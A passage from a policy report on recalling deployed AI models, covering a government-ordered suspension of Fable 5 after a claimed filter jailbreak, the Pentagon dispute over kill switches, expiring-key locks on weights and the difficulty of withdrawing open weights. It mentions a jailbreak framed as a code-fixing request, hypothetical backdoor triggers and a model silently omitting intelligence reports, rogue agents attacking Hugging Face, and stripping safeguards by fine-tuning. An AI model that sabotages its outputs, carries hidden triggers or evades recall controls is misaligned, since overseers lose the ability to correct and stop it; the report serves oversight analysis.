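Most customers lost access to a new model but could still use an older one. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot and said Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 still worked. The workplace software company Notion disabled Fable 5 and closed the incident 18 days and 19 hours later, according to Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026). Software that called Fable 5 directly and had no substitute configured received errors.

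Security teams had more to lose, because some were using Mythos to find flaws in their systems before attackers did. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the administration to lift the ban. They argued that the ban had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, warned that defenders have only a limited time to strengthen their systems before attackers make full use of AI, and that the ban shortened that time.

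The recall affected people abroad whose governments had no say in it. Nolan reports that the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug the infrastructure they control. Customers who agree have a reason to prefer models that nobody can withdraw, so a successful recall of one hosted model could make later recalls harder.

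O'Brien and colleagues had feared that developers would hesitate to withdraw a model once customers depended on it. Anthropic did resist requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily, and complied only when the government made them compulsory. Customer dependence probably doesn't fully explain this, because few businesses could have come to rely on a three-day-old model and Anthropic seems to have sincerely considered the finding trivial. But the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and withdrawing its flagship product would have been expensive however new it was.

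### The administration's case

The administration worried that a few prompts could get past Fable 5's filters and give the public access to abilities Anthropic had meant to reserve for selected partners. Fable 5 was a Mythos-class model with filters added, and Anthropic itself had described Mythos-class models as too dangerous for general release. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not raise the same concern because none exceeded the level Mythos had reached.

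A senior White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings, according to a summary by the news site We Got This Covered. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the administration had then reluctantly imposed the controls. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue (*They screwed us*, 2026).

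The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the export controls. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports that officials suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos, though it is unclear how they learned of this or which group they meant. Anthropic replied that the White House never raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. Some weeks earlier, the government had asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecoms company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly did so. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

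This history would help explain why the directive also covered Mythos 5. A way around Fable 5's filters is a weak reason to take Mythos 5 from trusted partners, who already had a version with fewer safeguards. Including Mythos 5 makes more sense if officials were also worried about who those partners were.

### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic argued that the finding was narrow and that the government had acted improperly. It said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, which defenders do every day. The directive gave no specific details of the national security concern, and Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. The company supported a government power to block unsafe deployments, but under a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. It also warned that applying the same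 standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

Anthropic later tested the claim that the bypass had revealed nothing special. It found that many less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read a copy of Amazon's report that Anthropic had given her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

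These tests support Anthropic's account of what Amazon had demonstrated. If a small, older model can produce the same code, publishing that code gives an attacker almost nothing new. But the tests don't show how well the same technique would have worked against a harder target, which was closer to the administration's worry. Anthropic's first statement, on June 12, was also milder than its later account. It described a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and Anthropic did not mention the exploit code until its June 30 post. Still, outside experts and the company's own teams had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. That makes a much more dangerous version of Amazon's technique less likely but doesn't rule it out.

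According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. No developer knows how to build these, as Anthropic had acknowledged at launch. The administration held this acknowledgment against the company, and one official complained to Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and had released the model anyway. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release. A source close to the company made the weaker claim that the government raised no objection after several notifications.

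The two sides had no agreed scale for deciding when a jailbreak justifies a recall. Anthropic has since proposed one and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack and how easily people can find it. Amazon's technique would probably have received a mixed score. In Anthropic's tests it added almost no ability, but it was a request to read code and fix its flaws, which takes little skill to write and which others could easily think of. The scale would have clarified the disagreement but might not have settled it, because an official who feared what Mythos might do next would still have given more weight to the model's full abilities than to Amazon's examples.

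### The new classifier and the staged return

Anthropic eventually fixed the problem by training a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, without changing the model itself. When the classifier blocks a request, the user receives a notice and the older Opus 4.8 handles the request instead. Anthropic reports that this stops Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, and that in the remainder the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The 99 percent figure applies only to Amazon's technique, and the rate would differ for others. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

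The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic had already given Fable 5's filters a safety margin by blocking many requests that were probably innocent, so that a slightly successful jailbreak would expose only low-risk material. It judged that Amazon's technique fell within that margin. The company therefore made a cautious filter stricter to block behaviour it considered routine defensive work, and honest programmers are the most affected. Vercel, another company that passes requests on to AI models, advised its customers to set up a fallback model (Zheng, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*).

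Access returned in stages, starting with the customers the government trusted most. On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, which *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes as more than 100 companies and federal agencies. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own services on July 1 and promised to restore it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible. The company was still coordinating with the government over Mythos access for its other partners, including those abroad.

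The suspension of Fable 5 lasted about eighteen and a half days, roughly a hundred times as long as the shutdown took to carry out. Anthropic might have avoided the recall if it had had the stricter filter ready on June 12. The source who described the government's thinking to Axios said the recall would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. But training and testing a reliable classifier takes longer than the 90 minutes Anthropic says it had. A short voluntary pause would have been the realistic alternative, and it might have harmed the company less than the order did.

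Anthropic has since created a team to monitor reports of jailbreaks around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, it has committed to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. It will also give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, so that the two can have some of these arguments before release.

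### Kimi K2.7 and the limits of recalling one model

Unlike the other models Anthropic named, Kimi K2.7 appears to have had public weights. Anthropic does not specify which version it tested, but the K2.7 model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI offers for download is Kimi K2.7-Code, which specialises in programming. The technology site Noqta dates its release to June 12, the day of the directive. The model's licence covers the weights as well as the code, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

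If Anthropic tested that version, the recall did very little to limit access to the ability that had prompted it. Anthropic could cut off every Fable 5 customer, but anyone with suitable hardware could download and run a model that found the same vulnerabilities and reproduced the same exploit. K2.7-Code has a trillion parameters, so an attacker would probably have had to rent the hardware. An attacker could also have used GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, which remained available through their developers' services, although those developers could have cut off a suspicious account.

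The recall did withhold any abilities that Fable 5 had and K2.7 lacked. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 has the same abilities behind its filters. If someone had been close to a broader jailbreak, taking the model offline would have gained valuable time. The case for the recall therefore depends on how likely that was, and the public evidence suggests it was unlikely.

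No comparable recall of K2.7-Code would have been possible. A user called The-JDdev soon put a mirror of Moonshot's repository on Hugging Face under the same name, *Kimi-K2.7-Code*, but listing a different licence. Unsloth also published the model there in another file format, as *Kimi K2.7 Code GGUF*. Even if Hugging Face removed all three pages, copies that users had already downloaded would remain.

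## Models on customers' clouds and in closed government networks

During the June 2026 recall, Anthropic could cut off Fable 5 on its own service, but it had to ask Amazon to cut it off on Amazon Bedrock. Many large customers use arrangements that give the developer even less direct control. A customer who says a model runs "in our own cloud" may mean any of three arrangements, and the developer's power to stop the model differs in each.

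### Three arrangements that customers call their own cloud

In a managed cloud service, the cloud company controls access to the model, but the service's label doesn't always make clear who has that control. From launch day, AWS offered Fable 5 through both Amazon Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS (AWS, 2026). Anthropic operates the latter, which uses Amazon's sign-in and billing, and can reject requests there itself, as it can on its own API. If a company's software inventory lists only "Claude, through AWS", the company won't know which of the two firms would cut it off or whose warnings to watch for.

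In a private deployment, the developer still has some influence if the customer's machines can reach the internet. The contract can require the customer to stop using the model on request, although a customer who refuses faces only a lawsuit, which may take years. The software can also include a licence check, which regularly contacts the developer's server and stops the software from running if the licence is no longer valid. Software companies have used such checks for decades, but an administrator with full control of the machine can remove the check or load the weights into a different program.

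The developer can also publish a corrected version, but the customer decides when to install it, and a careful customer tests a new version before relying on it. A customer that has fine-tuned its copy has another reason to wait, because it would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the new version. If that customer runs its fine-tuned model as an agent, the developer may have no way to stop the agent.

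In a closed network, which has no internet connection, licence checks and automatic updates do not work either. Someone on the customer's side has to bring in every file and carry out every instruction. The best evidence about this arrangement comes from a court dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over whether a supplier could switch off a model on a military network.

### The Pentagon's fear and Anthropic's answer

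US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. One of those companies, the defence contractor Palantir, hosted Claude inside secure military networks. The terms of use prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the Pentagon demanded a contract allowing all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused to drop those two limits. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk.

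Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, had asked what would happen if the model worked out what its users were doing on a mission "and it stops working", according to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools*. In a memorandum of March 2, he warned that Anthropic might disable the model or alter its behaviour during military operations. In its first court filing, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, the government added that Anthropic might alter the model before an operation began.

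This fear is reasonable for a hosted model, as Fable 5's customers discovered that June. The government's lawyers also repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and the model's safeguards hindered the agency's work by refusing some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem, and the court record contains no sign that the agency suspected malice.

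Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with a federal appeals court in Washington on April 22, states that the company has "no back door or remote kill switch" for Claude Gov on a classified network. According to the brief, Anthropic's staff cannot log in to a Pentagon system to change or disable a running model, and they cannot see how the Pentagon uses it. A deployed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot send it changes without the Pentagon's knowledge. Michael had argued in a later declaration that the company could still affect its models after delivery, and mentioned engineers with security clearances. Anthropic replied that only the Pentagon could give those engineers access, and that they would work under the Pentagon's supervision.

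The government has largely abandoned the idea of a back door. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin treated Anthropic's lack of access as undisputed and wrote that the government had "backed away from the thrust" of its risk assessment. The technical evidence came from Anthropic's employees, which would normally be a reason for caution, but the Pentagon and its contractors run the machines and had a strong incentive to show the court any back door they could find.

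### What the missing switch means for a recall

The facts that helped Anthropic in court would be a serious problem if Claude Gov turned out to be dangerous. For example, the model might start leaving out important reports when summarising intelligence, but only on a kind of classified material that Anthropic never sees. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but according to Lin's order, Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. So the Pentagon would have to notice the fault itself, decide whether to tell Anthropic and give the order to stop.

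Repair would also be slow. Engineers cannot patch Claude like ordinary software, so they have to train a new model to replace it. The cloud companies and the Pentagon then test the replacement before anyone uses it. These tests protect the military against careless or hostile suppliers, but they would also delay an urgent correction.

A supplier could also interfere without any connection, by training a model before delivery to fail in response to a particular phrase or situation. Pre-deployment testing makes this harder but can't rule it out, because nobody can test every possible input. Lin found nothing in the government's record to explain why its own tests would be inadequate, and no evidence that Anthropic had planned such interference. A hidden trigger would be a poor recall tool because it would work only while the customer didn't know about it, and a customer who found it would have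 good reason to discard everything else the supplier had sold.

### Where the litigation stands

Hegseth had used two procurement laws against Anthropic. In the case under one of them, Lin ruled on August 27, 2026, that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On September 25 the appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon systems under the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On October 13 Anthropic asked the court to rehear that case before all its judges, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists it as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed pro-government rulings in three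 major cases since 2018.

The lack of a kill switch did not protect Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting the kill switch question aside because the Pentagon would still have an unpredictable model, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer emphasized trust and the prospect that Anthropic would draw new red lines.

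Katsas later wrote the majority opinion. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, explains that the Act covers suppliers who might "manipulate" a system to "deny" its use. Anthropic argued that these words imply hostile intent. The majority disagreed, holding that a court should consider what a supplier does, not why. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, objecting that this would make a contractor a risk merely for being willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

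If the ruling stands, it will probably discourage suppliers from building recall switches into military products. Anthropic lost even though it had only contract terms. A supplier that could turn off a deployed model would fit the majority's reading of "deny" much more closely, even if it promised to use the switch only in an emergency.

### Seven months to remove Claude

The Pentagon's phase-out of Anthropic's products gives a rare indication of how long removal takes when the customer wants the model gone. In early March, the Pentagon's chief information officer told every part of the department to remove the products within 180 days, or by the start of September. Before the ban, people familiar with the dispute had told Defense One that replacing Claude could take from three months to a year or more.

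The department missed its deadline by about a month. On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Palantir's Maven Smart System, which sorts and analyses intelligence, had switched months earlier. According to a Korean news report, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), the BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. The Korean report puts the delay at two months, but the dates it gives imply little more than one. Removal took about seven months from the order to the reported end.

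Civilian agencies moved much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on February 27, the day of Trump's announcement. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on March 3, and the Treasury had removed the models by the end of that week. The Department of Homeland Security used a firewall, which is enough when employees reach a model over a network. These agencies had probably built less around Claude than the military had, so the type of deployment doesn't explain the whole difference in speed.

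A source close to Palantir told Scientific American for *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that it was simple to remove one model and install another. But the Pentagon also had to reconnect the software around the model, put each replacement through security reviews and check that it gave acceptable results. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months. She also worried that analysts who had learned where Claude tends to go wrong would keep looking for its mistakes while the new model made different ones.

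The seven-month phase-out is a poor estimate of how long an emergency shutdown would take. The Pentagon was in a military conflict and chose to keep using Claude while it prepared replacements. Had it believed the model was dangerous, it could have stopped the servers first, probably within hours at each site it knew about, and dealt with the consequences afterward. The phase-out shows how long the military might then have had to work without a full substitute. A commander who expects months of disruption will want strong evidence before ordering a shutdown.

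A commander willing to recall or shut down a model would still have needed to know where the copies were. Defense One reported in February that the Pentagon was asking its commands how much they used Anthropic's products because it lacked complete information.

### Weights that need a fresh key

A developer that hands over its weights can keep some control by encrypting them before delivery and sending the key only to protected hardware. The copy on the customer's disk is useless without the key. Protected hardware is a processor, or an isolated part of one, that decrypts data internally and keeps it hidden even from the machine's administrators. Nvidia has offered such a mode on its data-centre chips since the H100.

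Before the developer's server releases a key, it requests an attestation from the hardware. This is a statement of exactly which software the chip is running, signed with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. The server sends the key only if the developer has signed that version of the software. Without this check, the customer could write a version that ignores the key's expiry date.

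Software has to enforce the key's expiry date, because the key itself would still decrypt the weights in ten years. At expiry, the signed program has to erase the key, wipe the decrypted weights from memory and stop.

For example, a key might last seven days, and the program might request a new one every five days. On day 0, the server checks the attestation, confirms that the installation is on its list of customers and sends a key valid until day 7. On day 5, the program requests another key. Normally it receives one valid until day 12, and the users notice nothing. If the developer has revoked that installation, the server doesn't send a new key, and the program keeps using the old one until day 7, when it shuts the model down.

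The delay depends on when the developer revokes the installation. The copy runs for two more days if the developer does this just before the request on day 5, and for seven, the maximum, if it does so just after the server has issued a key. The average is four and a half days. The delay could be longer under a careless design in which each new key started only when the old one ended. The key issued on day 5 would then last until day 14, and a copy revoked just after that key was issued could run for nine more days.

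If fifty customers had evenly spread renewal dates, all fifty copies would still be running two days after a general revocation, forty after three days, twenty after five and none after seven. Unlike a recall by letter, revocation stops every copy by a known date, provided nobody has broken the lock.

The developer can change how long a key lasts and how often the program renews it, but each choice has a drawback. If a key lasts L days and the program renews it every R days, a revoked copy runs for at most L days and for L − R/2 days on average. If the connection to the key server fails, the customer can count on only L − R days before the model stops.

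| Key lasts | Program renews it | Longest run after revocation | Average run after revocation | Outage the customer can always survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Every 6 hours | 24 hours | 21 hours | 18 hours |
| 7 days | Every 5 days | 7 days | 4.5 days | 2 days |
| 7 days | Every day | 7 days | 6.5 days | 6 days |
| 90 days | Every 60 days | 90 days | 60 days | 30 days |

The last row might suit a closed network, where a courier has to carry the attestation out and a signed renewal back in. The program there also needs a clock that the customer can't turn back. Protected hardware can keep a counter that only goes up, or the key can expire after a fixed number of requests instead of a number of days.

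None of these settings is fast enough to stop a rogue agent in the act. OpenAI's agents could have finished their three-day attack on Hugging Face before a seven-day key expired. On a connected system, the program can check every few minutes for a signed order to stop. The expiring key is then a backstop for customers who block the order, ignore it or have forgotten that the installation exists.

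### How the lock can fail

The lock's main weakness is that the customer owns the machine. Researchers have extracted secrets from protected processors by attaching equipment to computers in their possession. Someone who obtains the key or the decrypted weights this way once can then run the model on any suitable hardware without renewal. Ansari lists two related dangers: a model's operator may subvert attestation or lie about which model it is running. A state would probably have the resources to do either, so a lock on a military customer's machines will hold only as long as the customer wants it to.

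The lock is more useful with other customers, such as banks, which are unlikely to attack their own processors to keep a model that its supplier has declared dangerous. It also protects against theft. Each private deployment gives thieves another place to look for the weights, but a thief who takes an encrypted disk without the key gains very little.

Outages are a more ordinary problem. If the key server fails for longer than the customers' safety margin, models in hospitals and factories stop even though nothing is wrong with them. An attacker who took over the server could stop them all deliberately, or keep renewing a copy that the developer wanted to shut down. The developer therefore needs several servers in different places and a plan for its own bankruptcy, such as an independent organisation that could issue renewals. Keys that last longer reduce the risk from outages, but the table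 shows how much they delay a recall.

Some customers will reject any lock that a supplier controls, as the Pentagon's buying strategy suggests. Trope writes in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that the department needs the rights to modify and upgrade its AI systems with or without the contractor's participation, and a lock that only the contractor can open would defeat that purpose.

Hardware that requires both the supplier and the customer to sign every update can address part of the objection. The supplier then cannot change the model's behaviour without the customer's approval, but it can still switch the model off by refusing to provide a key.

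A workable compromise might let either the supplier or the customer renew the key. If the supplier refused, a senior official could sign a renewal for the customer and keep the model running. This gives up the guarantee that a recalled copy will stop, but an organisation could no longer keep using a dangerous model just because nobody had read the warning, since an official would have to sign for it.

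### What the contract should settle

Where hardware cannot force a stop, stopping a model depends mostly on the contract. The Pentagon dispute shows how badly that can go if the two sides mix safety with other disagreements. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits, which he described as an approval role in military operations. Anthropic denied wanting a veto and offered contract language that disclaimed one. A customer in such a dispute would find it hard to believe that a sudden recall notice was only about safety.

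A revocation clause should cover only safety recalls, not disputes over payment or permitted uses. It should state what evidence the developer must provide and how quickly the customer must stop using the model. The deadline might be four hours for an agent that can act on outside systems and three days for a model that only summarises documents. A customer that disagrees should stop using the model before disputing the recall, and a refund for the lost service would make that easier to accept. If a military customer insists on making the final decision itself, the clause can at least name the official who must decide and set a deadline.

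Before a private deployment goes live, the developer and the customer should have the following in place:

- An inventory of installations, including backups, test systems and fine-tuned versions, with the exact model version and location of each. For a managed service it should record which company operates the model.
- Named contacts on both sides who can be reached at night, with deputies. The person at the customer needs the authority to stop the model, and on a classified network also the clearance to discuss what went wrong.
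- A revocation clause with the terms described above, and a rehearsal in which the developer sends a test notice and times how long the customer takes to stop one installation.
- A tested fallback, already through its security review. Michael told Vincent that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, whatever its quarrel with Anthropic. A second model from the same developer may share the fault, so the fallback should come from another supplier or not use AI at all.
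- Proof of deletion. A signed statement from the customer shows who is responsible if a copy turns up later, but it can't show that no copy exists. With encrypted weights, protected hardware can also report that it has destroyed the key, which makes the encrypted backups unreadable as well unless someone has kept the key elsewhere. The developer should keep its own secure copy for investigators.

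## What can be withdrawn after the weights are public

A developer that publishes a model's weights has no list of everyone who holds a copy, unlike one that installs its model for fifty customers and can write to all of them. Most holders of published weights have agreed to nothing beyond a licence. Bengio and colleagues conclude that once weights are available for download, nobody can roll back every existing copy. Companies that publish weights accept this too. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can never undo an open release. Three of the eight authors work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its leading models.

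In April 2025, OpenAI replaced a faulty version of GPT-4o within days because it ran every copy itself. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which has over three million downloads a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If that model had a similar fault, OpenAI could not replace the copies people had already downloaded.

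### Why the copies stay in use

The developer loses control of the weights once someone first downloads them. The user's computer saves the weights, and the program that runs the model then reads them from the local disk. The program doesn't need to contact the developer, so the developer can't refuse requests and normally never learns of them.

Anyone who has the weights can upload them to another account or site, share them over a peer-to-peer network, or give a colleague a copy on a disk. These copies work as well as the original, and deleting the original does not affect them.

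Many of the copies in circulation are compressed, with each number stored at lower precision so that the model needs less memory. A model with seven billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per number but only about 3.5 at four bits, which an ordinary laptop can hold. The simplest way for a site to find copies of a banned file is to search for its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Changing even one number in the file changes the hash, so this search misses compressed copies.

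Other copies behave differently from the original because users have fine-tuned them for a task, merged them with another model or trained them to stop refusing requests. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee (2026) put the cost of stripping the safeguards from a recent Z.AI model at a few thousand dollars of computing. Protections that the developer trains in before release can raise that cost, but Casper and colleagues expect that enough further training would undo any of them. An altered model then spreads under a different name, often passed on by several users in several countries, and may keep the original's faults.

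A copy can also run where no outsider can reach it. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the House committees found a Chinese military project that called for running models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet.

Publishing a corrected version of an open-weight model helps less than correcting a hosted one, because users can keep the old version, and anyone using the dangerous ability has good reason to. Users can also choose not to run the filters that some developers publish with their weights.

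### Whom a partial withdrawal reaches

Developers, sharing sites and hosting companies can still make a model harder to get and less widely used. Their measures reach different people.

| Step | Whom it reaches | Who can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| The developer deletes its download page | People who have not yet downloaded the model and look only in the official place | Everyone with a copy, and anyone who finds a re-upload |
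| The developer changes the licence for later versions | Companies that want the later versions and respect licences | Users of the version already released |
| The developer warns users | Holders who follow its announcements and want to avoid the harm | Holders who never hear, and those who want the dangerous ability |
| The developer publishes a safer replacement | Holders who keep their software up to date | Anyone who prefers the old version |
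| A model-sharing site removes copies | People who search that site | People who use other sites or already have the file |
| A hosting company stops serving the model | Its customers, including any who were misusing the model | Customers who find another host or run the model themselves |

Deleting the page works best in the first hours, before many people have the file, but even a few hours may be too long. A model with 140 billion parameters takes up about 280 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection can download that in under 40 minutes.

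A new licence is the weakest of these measures against a dangerous model. The House committees report that some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such changes can make the next version harder to get, but they don't disable the one already released. Even the original terms are difficult to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence forbade it. People who upload altered versions also don't reliably copy the original conditions, so restrictions tend to disappear.

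Unlike the other steps, a warning can also help attackers. To persuade a hospital to replace its model, the developer has to explain what is wrong, and attackers can learn from that explanation what the model can do for them. Software companies handle a similar problem by telling the most exposed users about a flaw before announcing it publicly. An AI developer could do the same with the hosting companies and large users it knows about, which would at least give them a head start on attackers.

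Model-sharing sites have more influence than the developer over people who haven't yet obtained the weights. Bengio and colleagues describe removal from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face as a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, though a motivated person can still find a copy elsewhere. The sites' terms can also ban models modified for harmful purposes. Tse and colleagues see these platforms as the natural place for identity checks and monitoring once people can use the model without going through the developer. A site that required an account for every download could also send a recall notice to everyone who downloaded the weights there, but the notice would miss people who got them from someone else.

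How much hosting companies can limit a model's use depends on its size. Few people own machines that can run a trillion-parameter model, so most of its users probably send their requests to a company that serves it. If that company drops the model, their requests fail at once, as they would if a developer shut down a model it hosted itself. If all the major hosts dropped the model on the same day, they could end most of its use, but the number of copies would barely change. Their cooperation matters much less for a model that fits on a laptop. The hosts are also competitors in different countries, and any host that keeps serving the model gains the others' customers.

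### The withdrawal of WizardLM-2 in April 2024

On April 15, 2024, researchers at Microsoft released WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and within hours Microsoft deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face. In a post that Android Authority dates to April 16, the team said it had "accidentally missed" a required step, testing the model for toxic output. In a reply on Hugging Face, the researchers blamed their unfamiliarity with a release process that had changed since their last model, and promised to restore the weights after finishing the test.

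404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had downloaded WizardLM 2 before Microsoft deleted it. According to Windows Report's *Microsoft's efforts to take down the unrefined WizardLM 2 go in vain*, they uploaded it again through several channels. The person who restored the smaller model wrote on its new page that these were the files Microsoft had taken down. That page lists the Apache 2.0 licence, whose copyright permission is irrevocable, so Microsoft probably had no copyright claim against anyone who shared the files under the licence's terms.

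Not all hosting companies followed Microsoft in withdrawing the model either. The cloud company OctoAI had begun serving the larger model almost immediately, and it responded to the withdrawal by running its own toxicity tests. It published the results later that week in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, where it still invited readers to try the model. OctoAI listed the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", after the model from the French company Mistral on which Microsoft had built it, so anyone checking hosts for the name WizardLM would have missed it.

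Copies of the model were still available years after its withdrawal. DeepInfra, another hosting company, was still offering the smaller version in April 2026 (*WizardLM-2-7B*, 2024). Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B* (2024), a copy of the larger version that a user had uploaded, was still online that July. Microsoft did keep control of a third model, with 70 billion parameters, which it had announced but not yet uploaded.

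The WizardLM-2 case is better evidence about copying than about takedowns. Microsoft had skipped a test but found no danger, and it had promised to bring the model back, so sharing sites and hosting companies had little reason to remove it. They might have cooperated much more if the model had helped people make a pathogen, and could then have cleared it from public pages and hosts' catalogues. Private copies would have remained, because people downloaded the model before anyone announced a problem.

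### Tracing an altered model to its source

A site that agrees to remove a dangerous model must then recognise copies of it. Copies with the original name and hash are easy to find, but others may have new names, lower precision, further training or parts of another model mixed in. Researchers have developed two main ways of tracing such copies to the original model.

A developer can watermark a model by planting an identifying mark before release. Some watermarks appear in the model's text. The software that chooses each next word slightly favours certain words, which leaves a statistical pattern that a detector can find in a long enough passage. With open weights, users run their own software and can switch this off. Other watermarks are part of the weights. The developer can train the model to give an odd, fixed reply to a secret phrase, or add a faint pattern of noise across the parameters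 that can be found later by someone who knows it.

Watermarks in the weights are harder to remove, but ordinary changes to a model can erase many of them. Casper and colleagues cite tests in which compression, fine-tuning, merging and pruning (deleting the less useful parts of a network) could make current watermarks undetectable. A user may destroy a watermark without knowing it was there. Some designs withstand much more modification than others, but they remain vulnerable to distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the old one's answers. The new model can gain much of the original's ability without containing any of its weights.

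The second method, heritage inference, needs no preparation by the developer. Training starts from random numbers, so two models that different teams trained separately end up with unrelated weights, even if they behave alike. But a fine-tuned model keeps most of its parent's structure. Researchers can test statistically whether the similarity between two sets of weights could be a coincidence, which takes little computing for a single pair. Other researchers have used the weights alone to reconstruct family trees of models.

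Applying this to a whole sharing site is much harder. Charting how all the models on Hugging Face are related would take millions of comparisons with current methods, and users may upload thousands of new models a day. A recall is easier because the site only has to compare each model with the one it wants to remove. Özcan and colleagues found more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face in July 2025, so searching for one model's descendants would have taken about 200,000 comparisons, which seems manageable.

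Errors may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. If a test wrongly flagged one unrelated model in a hundred, a search through 200,000 models would wrongly flag about 2,000. The site would need a slower second check before deleting anything, and an appeals process for people whose models it removed by mistake. The test could also miss real descendants. Existing methods deal mainly with models with a single parent, and they have trouble with merged models, distillation into a different architecture and copies that people have disguised.

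Most of these comparisons also need the weights, which companies that sell access to a model do not share. Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, for example, built its flagship model Composer 2 on a base model from Moonshot AI. According to IANS, this became public only when an independent developer identified the base. Casper and colleagues mention newer research that infers a model's ancestry from its answers alone, which could make such discoveries more common.

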